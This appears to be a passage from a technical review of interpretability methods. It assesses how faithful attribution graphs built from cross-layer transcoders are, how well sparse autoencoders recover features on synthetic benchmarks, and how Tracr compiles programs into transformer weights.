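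To study a prompt, they build a version of the replacement model for that prompt alone:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on the others) and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. They replace every MLP output with the CLT's prediction, keeping the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the prediction.

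This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the added errors make up for whatever the transcoder misses. Even a transcoder that predicted nothing would match just as well, so the match is not evidence that the two models work alike.

With attention and scaling fixed, each feature's threshold is the only nonlinear step left. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is therefore the product $z_s\, w_{s \to t}$. Suppose the Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin". The edge is 1.5, and if the other edges into the "Austin" feature total 0.7, its total input is 2.2. Input tokens, output tokens and errors are also nodes in the graph. Errors have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the replacement model does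 not account for them.

A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then manually group features that have similar roles. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping, and it identified the intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs for questions about capitals. This shows that labelling can be automated, but it doesn't test whether the original model takes that step.

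### How much the graph depends on errors

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the replacement model without the frozen values or the added errors. They tested it on tokens that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and the largest CLT gave the same top token about half the time. The test leaves out confident predictions, which are probably the easiest to copy, but the errors still accumulate across layers enough to change many answers.

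Two scores measure how much a graph relies on the added errors. Both use the absolute values of the edges, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.

- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the input tokens instead of ending at an error.

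Suppose a chain of three steps leads from a token to the output, and errors supply 20% of the input at every step. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for a CLT and for PLTs with the same total number of features:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
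| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so most of the gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. Compounding 0.80 over 2.3 steps gives 0.60, and compounding 0.78 over 3.7 steps gives 0.40, both close to the actual replacement scores. This rough calculation suggests that a CLT can get a higher replacement score by taking fewer steps, whether or not the original model does.

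Scores have since risen. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But a higher replacement score doesn't always go with a closer match to the original model's outputs. In a joint report by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders to match the original's output probabilities. This reduced the mismatch (KL divergence) from 0.33 to 0.20, but also slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

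### Testing the graph on the original model

Neither score involves intervening on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing a feature's contribution inside the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. They measure mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly the original model and its stand-in respond to such changes.

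On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in the features downstream. The size of the change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. A feature's total influence on the output in the graph also predicted how much ablating it changed the output, and did so better than its direct edge to the output or its activation.

The method partly guarantees the 0.72 correlation, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost the same linear calculation in both models, so an ablation is nearly certain to confirm it. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, ablating A will weaken B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, and only the effect on C tests the graph. The correlation covers both kinds of effect, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict the indirect ones. It also ignores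 whether an effect is positive or negative.

A broader test makes the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compares the results at each later layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. This agreement is decent but far from exact, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of the squared size of the change unexplained even after the best rescaling. Over further layers, the changes gradually agreed less in direction, and their sizes diverged badly. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scaling factors cause the mismatch in size.

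PLTs had cosine similarities broadly similar to the CLT's in this test, so the CLT's much higher replacement score did not come with clearly better mechanistic faithfulness. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better than smaller ones but were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

In individual case studies, the interventions mostly had the expected effects, but these checks were coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, looked only at the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero did too little. When Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit.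 By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The experiment supports the separation into two paths, but the graph was not enough to predict the new answer.

A method that doesn't use transcoders also supports the Texas step. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question through the raw MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. The model is different, so this doesn't confirm the details of the Haiku graph, but it makes the intermediate step less likely to be an artefact of the CLT.

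### What the graphs leave out

Because circuit tracing freezes the attention patterns, the graphs don't explain why the model attends where it does. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused the prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it followed the first "Aunt". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter next to 1945, but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct.

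The graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model may make up an answer because these features stayed off, but an ordinary graph has no node for them. On unusual prompts, error nodes can hide almost all of the computation. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

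Each graph covers a single prompt, so a general method that the model uses across prompts can be hard to see. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Those features may give the right sum on each prompt while splitting up the structure the model uses for all of them.

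### A transcoder that memorises what the model did not

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, trains a transcoder on a model with a known mechanism. The model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the training data, each $x_i$ is either 0 or a random number between $-1$ and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the two ReLU terms for each number.

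Olah then made one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original model processes $p$ like any other input. The transcoder's training penalises active features, and memorising $p$ lowers that penalty because one feature can replace three. Such features appeared when $p$ was repeated often enough and the sparsity penalty was strong enough.

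To see how the mechanisms differ, suppose that $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and no other feature is active near $p$. On $p$ itself, the feature's input is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the transcoder's output is correct. If the first number drops to 0.5, the model returns $(0.5, 1, 1)$ for the first three entries. The transcoder returns $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, because it makes each of these outputs depend on all three inputs through the feature, whose input is now $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$.

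The Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input, reveals this difference. At $p$, the model's Jacobian has entries only on the diagonal, while the transcoder's has nonzero entries throughout the block for the first three numbers. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Computing whole Jacobians takes a lot of compute, so the training compares their effects on random directions, which gives the same penalty on average. This Jacobian matching removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three repeated numbers were still slightly inaccurate.

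Matching the Jacobian may not work as well in large models. A transcoder can reduce the penalty without becoming more faithful by using features that have large weights but are barely active, which change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Also, if a model uses superposition to spread one feature over ten neurons that serve other features too, its Jacobian will include small side effects that a good explanation should ignore. Olah therefore recommends improving the match without aiming for a perfect one.

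### A transcoder that skips a step

A CLT can also leave out an intermediate step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer model by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Each input is 1 or $-1$. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

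If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. So $e + f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines these results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the model's outputs perfectly. The PLTs had second-layer features that read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real second layer does. With enough pressure for sparsity, the CLT never used its second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Another four activated on inputs where one of the pairs was equal.

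The CLT's graph would therefore show the inputs producing $i$ directly. Stopping $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from reaching the second layer exposes the mistake, because the real model then always gives $i = 0$, while the CLT's answer doesn't change.

The CLT takes this shortcut because writing to another layer costs it very little. Anthropic's sparsity penalty for CLTs is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\bigr)$$

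where $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 writes to four layers with vectors of length 1. Their joint length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so the cost is $\tanh(2c)$. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would cost $4\tanh(c)$. For small $c$, the single feature costs half as much. For large $c$, where tanh levels off at 1, it costs a quarter as much. In a CLT that simply keeps the $k$ most active features, extra decoder vectors cost nothing.

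Shortcuts usually need more features, so the size of the dictionary limits them. With ten pairs instead of two, a lookup table would need a feature for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations that make the expression true, whereas the two-step method needs only 21 neurons. The penalty applies only to active features, and only one of the 1,024 would be active at a time, so a CLT with millions of features could still use shortcuts for many common inputs.

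Lange and colleagues suggest penalising the length of each decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to four layers would be penalised about as much as four features. They had not trained a CLT this way. Another researcher tried it on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs skip steps in real models, a disproportionate share of their active features should be in the early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers throughout. But one of the groups in Lindsey and colleagues' joint report found that the number of active features generally rose through the model and fell sharply only in the last few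 layers.

In Gemma-2-2B, Lange and colleagues measured how much the features in each layer contributed directly to the top output token. Nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers in the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graphs. It is unclear whether they used 60 prompts, as stated in the text, or 45, as stated in the figure caption. The two kinds of transcoder came from different developers, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

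A shift towards early layers would occur even if the CLT were faithful, because CLTs are designed to merge repeated features. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, the PLT graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. This simplification is harmless if the later layers only amplify the same signal. But Ameisen and colleagues also noticed that the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and that the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, so if it happens in the original model, the CLT graph is unfaithful.

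Lange and colleagues' most detailed case is the MIT licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs, and together they produce the answer. The prediction therefore seems to rely partly on general grammar. The CLT graph has no group for present-tense verbs, and its features for "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

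Some independent evidence supports the verb features. They fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. These results make it likely that the model can use this grammatical information, but they don't show that it needs the information to recite the MIT licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this case.

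### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

One reader replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. They suggested giving the XOR model inputs other than 1 and $-1$, where a lookup table would probably fail. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should also work on new inputs and that the test could be worth running on real language models. But Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions, because two models could agree on every input while using different mechanisms. For example, one could multiply by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

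The reader's standard seems sufficient for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to change the model. Ablating the running total would break the model that adds repeatedly, but the other model might not have a running total to ablate. Someone with the wrong circuit would then mispredict the effect of the ablation, even though the circuit gave the right output for every ordinary input.

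### A replication on a partly known mechanism

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire tried circuit tracing on GPT-2's Greater-Than task, which Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already studied in detail. They had identified MLP neurons that suppress years before the start year and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, of which 79 were active on average. The CLT matched GPT-2's top token 59% of the time.

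Goodfire built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then checked how its most influential features behaved with other start years. Many were clearly relevant. The top feature for the answer "18" fires before the larger years in texts full of dates, including one in Roman numerals.

But the match with the known neurons was loose. That top feature promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another feature contributes only when the start year is 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promotes even years after odd ones and also fires on the "and" in "pros and cons".

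This is good evidence that circuit tracing can find relevant features without the manual experiments the earlier study needed, but weaker evidence that the CLT uses GPT-2's mechanism. Goodfire selected the features using one prompt, which may have favoured those specific to 1711, and chose clear or interesting examples by hand. The analysis also covers only each feature's direct contribution to the output, so it could miss a comparison that several features perform together.

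### Comparing transcoders with the layers they replace

Transcoders seem to recover a layer's own units better than SAEs do. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a model with known neurons, transcoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, against 0.465 for SAEs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match a single MLP neuron. In later layers, these features often accounted for about half or more of all feature activations.

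Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, as Olah had proposed. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to that of the real MLP layer. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. The other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, and the two shared only about 22,000 features, nearly half of which were neuron features.

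These results seriously challenge the reading of every node in an attribution graph as a step in the model, but they don't show that the other features are all wrong. Jacobians describe only small changes, and superposition would lower the similarity even for a good transcoder. In one case, transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented the colour red more cleanly than any of those neurons did individually.

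After a small learned correction, a model that kept only the most active raw neurons matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's final output. But attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from one widely used family of transcoders.

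Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The correlation would fit with the skipped steps in the XOR model, but a feature that several layers really compute together would not resemble a single neuron either. Researchers could tell these cases apart by blocking the signal between the layers in the original model, which would disrupt a multi-step computation much more than one in which each layer contributes separately.

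## Synthetic activations with known features

Researchers have no list of an ordinary language model's true features to compare an SAE with, but they can make artificial activations whose true features they know. They invent a set of feature directions, mix a few of them at a time into vectors, and train an SAE on the vectors alone. They then check whether the SAE's decoder directions match the invented ones. SAEs often fail this test even when they reconstruct the vectors well. But the results vary greatly with how the vectors are made, and nobody knows which method produces vectors most like a real model's activations.

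### Measuring recovery

Each artificial vector is a sparse sum of true features,

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of true feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given vector. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, score the recovery of a true feature by its cosine similarity to the nearest SAE feature:

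$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that some SAE feature points in exactly the right direction. At 0.8, 36% of the SAE feature's squared length still points elsewhere. Reconstruction has a separate score, explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

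This is 1 if the SAE rebuilds every vector perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average vector.

A high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof for a linear autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. If the columns of its decoder $W$ are at right angles, replacing $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation, changes the individual features but not the reconstructions, because $WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$. For example, if the two true features lie along the axes of a plane, an autoencoder whose directions are rotated by 45 degrees has an explained variance of 1 but a recovery of 0.71 for each feature.

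The sparsity penalty is supposed to rule out the rotated dictionary. A vector with one true feature needs one activation in the correct dictionary and two in the rotated one, so the rotated dictionary has a larger penalty. Synthetic experiments test whether training finds the sparser solution.

### Equal and unequal firing rates

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made vectors that contained 20 of them on average. They trained four types of SAE:

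- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each vector.
- BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of vectors.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.
- Matryoshka has nested groups of features, each of which must reconstruct the vector without the features outside it.

Every SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. These settings matched the true values, which nobody knows for a language model.

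In the first experiment, all the true features fired equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a recovery score above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each vector leaves less room for alternative solutions.

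In the second experiment, firing rates ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, because a few features of real SAEs fire often and most fire rarely. Explained variance was 0.71 for all four SAE types, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

SAEs recover frequent features better than rare ones because training minimises the average error. A feature's contribution to that average is proportional to how often it fires, so recovering the most common feature reduces the average error about 20,000 times as much as recovering the rarest. Training also includes far more examples of the most common feature, which appears about 63,000 times in a million vectors, while the rarest appears about three times. At these firing rates, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59%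 of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the rest.

This bias matters for attribution because a rare feature may be decisive on the few prompts where it fires. An SAE that lacks the feature can only assign its contribution to other features or leave it in the SAE error.

### Was the test easy?

Korznikov and colleagues describe their setup as a simplified check and expect more realistic data to be harder. But the setup may be harder than a real model in one respect, because its vectors have one active feature for every five dimensions. The SAEs they trained on Gemma-2-2B had 80–320 active features in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 7 to 29.

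Crowding matters because the features overlap, so projecting a vector onto one true direction also picks up interference from the other active features. Here that interference has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, compared with a typical feature strength of 1. Even an encoder that projected onto all the true directions would therefore give roughly 50 inactive features higher values than a typical active one. But TopK's success with equal firing rates shows that the vectors contained enough information to find the directions, so the other three types failed at a task that was possible, though not necessarily easy.

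*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Its vectors had 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features, so they were less crowded. It used 16 settings, which varied in the number of true features and how unequal their firing rates were. The table shows the average cosine similarity between true and SAE features, matched one to one, when all features fired equally often.

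| Number of true features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

Both types did well with the smallest dictionary and badly with the largest. TopK failed first, although it had been by far the best type in the other study. Its advantage there evidently depended on the data or the training settings.

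Choi and colleagues also tested their own method, ConSDL, which has no encoder and finds the feature activations for each vector by solving a separate optimisation problem. It recovered nearly all the true directions and activations in all 16 settings, so the vectors contained the necessary information and the SAEs failed to extract it. This is the strongest evidence that SAE training can miss the kind of features it is designed to find. The result doesn't show that ConSDL finds the true features of a language model, whose activations may not be generated in the same way as these synthetic vectors.

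Part of the problem is the encoder, which has to estimate all the activations in a single pass. Choi and colleagues kept the decoder of the ReLU SAE fixed and recalculated the activations by optimisation. With 3,072 true features, this raised the correlation between the estimated and true activations from 0.833 to 0.975. With 12,288, it rose only from 0.157 to 0.168, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

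They found that methods that learned similar dictionaries from different random starting points tended to recover more of the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions. Researchers can also measure this consistency on real models. It suggests recovery but doesn't prove it, because a method could make the same mistake every time, such as missing rare features.

Another failure is less severe than it looks. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU SAEs on mixtures of 256 features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full set of features at a cosine of 0.95. The SAE feature nearest to a typical true feature had a cosine of 0.47–0.73 with it, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.34 expected for random directions. Training twice as long made almost no difference,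 and neither did training on the small batches normally used in practice.

However, these SAEs were hardly sparse. Each vector contained only four to eight true features, but at least 75 SAE features were active on average, counting even tiny activations. With more active features than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct the vectors using almost any directions. Someone who got this result on a language model would probably change the settings and retrain. Plascencia's experiment is therefore good evidence that near-perfect reconstruction can be meaningless, but weaker evidence about the SAEs used in practice.

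### Adding hierarchy and correlation

In the experiments of Korznikov and Choi, each feature fires independently of the others, which is unlikely in a real model. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already used groups of correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, combine correlation with several other kinds of structure in a standard benchmark. It generates vectors as follows:

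1. It starts with 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, adjusted slightly to reduce their overlap.
2. It draws which features fire. Some are much more common than others, and weak correlations make certain features tend to fire together.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent does, as "dog" implies "animal". At most one child of the same parent can fire, since one animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
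4. It draws the strength of each active feature, scales a child's strength with its parent's, and adds the directions together.

Each vector has about 34 active features. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, fewer than the true number, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same to hold for SAEs trained on language models.

The hierarchy matters because it can cause a known failure called absorption. If "dog" never fires without "animal", an SAE can reduce the number of active features by learning one feature for dogs, which includes the animal direction, and another for all other animals. The second feature looks like an "animal" feature but stays off on text about dogs. An attribution would then give "animal" no credit even if the model used that information.

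The benchmark scores directions and activations separately. The direction score pairs SAE features with true features one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity across pairs. The activation score, F1, measures how well an SAE feature's firing matches that of its nearest true feature. It combines precision (how often the true feature is present when the SAE feature fires) with recall (how often the SAE feature fires when the true feature is present).

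Matryoshka SAEs did best of the five SAE types, with an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes averaged 0.974, so a linear method can detect these features more accurately than the SAEs did. But the probes had a large advantage, because they were trained on examples labelled with the correct answers and the test covered only the 4,096 most frequent features.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit whatever remains of the vector, explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the vectors even better and recovered the features even less well. On a language model, a researcher would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction, because the true features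 are unknown.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on the same benchmark. TopK was again the best, with an average cosine of 0.644 when 20 features were active and 0.825 when 100 were. Matryoshka was the worst (0.309 and 0.375), although it had been the best in the original study, which didn't include plain TopK. The two studies used different recovery scores and training settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but Matryoshka's reversal is still a reason not to rely on either ranking.

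Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's advantage an artefact of their simplified data. They point out that on Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs scored little better than versions with random frozen parts. But they also argue that the scores used in that comparison can't show whether an SAE has found real features. If so, the comparison also can't show that TopK's advantage has disappeared.

### From the right direction to a causal effect

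Nothing reads these synthetic vectors, so the experiments test whether an SAE finds the right features but not whether an attribution correctly describes their effects. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, adds a small output stage. A toy network compresses 32 inputs, which serve as the true features, into 8 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

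Training gave some inputs more weight than others, and the network represented 22 inputs well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on $h$. One with 4 active features was good, and another with 13 was deliberately poor.

Bal matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. For each match, the ablation test used inputs that contained only the true feature, and the steering test used inputs without it. A match counted as inert if the SAE feature fired on none of 500 inputs that contained the true feature, because there was then nothing to ablate.

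| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: inert matches, out of all 22 | 2 | 17 |
| Rerun: matches with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 | 18 |
| Rerun: inert matches among those | 2 | 3 |

The paper's abstract mistakenly reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold were inert. That figure comes from the 17 inert matches in the first run, only one of which passed the threshold. The relevant rates, from the rerun, are 2 of 22 (9%) and 3 of 18 (17%).

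The results also differ between runs, and the difference is unexplained. Over three random seeds, poor SAEs of this kind had recovered an average of 11% of the features, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. In the rerun, the figure was 82%. Bal attributes the changed counts to a stricter training procedure that led to different weights, but this is a very large change for the same configuration, so the results for the poor SAE deserve little weight.

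The inert matches in the rerun all occurred because the network had stored some pairs of true features in opposite directions. An SAE feature aligned with one member of a pair fired for that member and never for the other. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so the same SAE feature counted as a nearly perfect match for both. In the good SAE, one match had a cosine of 0.9997 even though the SAE feature never fired for the true feature it was matched to.

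Korznikov and colleagues use a measure that keeps the sign, which would have ruled out that match. Another SAE feature may well have matched instead, since the good SAE reconstructs the vectors fairly accurately and something in it presumably represents the second member of each pair. These cases may therefore reflect a flaw in the matching more than a failure of the SAE.

The inert features also had strong effects when steered. Giving them negative activations changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. But these SAEs cannot produce negative activations. Each inert feature points opposite to the true feature, so subtracting it is the same as adding the true feature by hand. The effect therefore isn't evidence that the SAE feature represents the true one.

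Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 Small, using prompts for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had an SAE feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of the seven matches was inert. With so few matches, the true rate of inert matches could be anywhere from below 1% to above 50%.

One researcher did the audit, with one training run per SAE in the rerun, so its exact counts are unlikely to hold elsewhere. The larger experiments give better support to its general point that a correct direction doesn't guarantee correct activations. Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAE had an average cosine of 0.983 with 3,072 true features, but its activations correlated at only 0.833 with the true ones. Attribution needs both the direction and the activations to be right, because a feature that fails to fire gets an attribution of zero even if its direction is accurate.

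### How far the results carry over

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a synthetic test establishes recovery only for the generator that produced the data. Success carries over to a language model only if the model's activations resemble the generated ones in the ways that matter. Such success can also be fragile. In Choi and colleagues' results, the same ReLU SAE's score fell from 0.983 to 0.367 when only the dictionary size changed.

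Failures on synthetic activations are more informative than successes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when every feature is linear by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This argument is persuasive for general weaknesses, such as the bias towards frequent features, which follows from the training objective. But a synthetic test can be harder than the real task, so it is a less reliable guide to how many features an SAE will miss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features overlap in their benchmark about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If Gemma has far fewer, its features may be easier to separate.

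All these generators represent each feature as a single fixed direction and combine features by addition. Real models may not represent every concept this way. If a model represents numbers along a helix, as some evidence mentioned earlier suggests, no single direction corresponds to "number", so cosine similarity to one direction is the wrong measure of recovery. An SAE might cover the helix with many separate features that each look meaningful but are not units the model uses.

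The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful, but relaxing it probably wouldn't help SAEs recover them. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found modest support for this when they strengthened the correlations in their benchmark. F1 fell slightly and direction scores were mixed, while explained variance rose for most SAE types, probably because the SAEs merged features that often fired together.

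Even a generator with the right kinds of structure needs values for settings such as the number of features, how often they fire and how deep the hierarchy goes. Nobody knows these values for a language model, so they have to be guessed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the same generator to audit SAEBench scores, so its audit depends on the same guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the most important limitation to be "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has yet thought to include.

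## Language models built so that their mechanism is known

Synthetic activations can't show whether an attribution describes a computation correctly, because no model computes anything with them. Testing this requires a working model whose mechanism is at least partly known. Researchers have compiled programs into a network's weights, trained networks on board games, worked out in advance the mechanism behind one behaviour of a real language model, and trained language models with few enough active parts to understand. Models whose mechanisms are known with more certainty usually resemble ordinary language models less.

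### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Users write the program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations compute a value separately at each token, as an MLP layer does, and others select certain tokens and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

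One example program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". Given "xacx", it marks each token with 1 or 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each token, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
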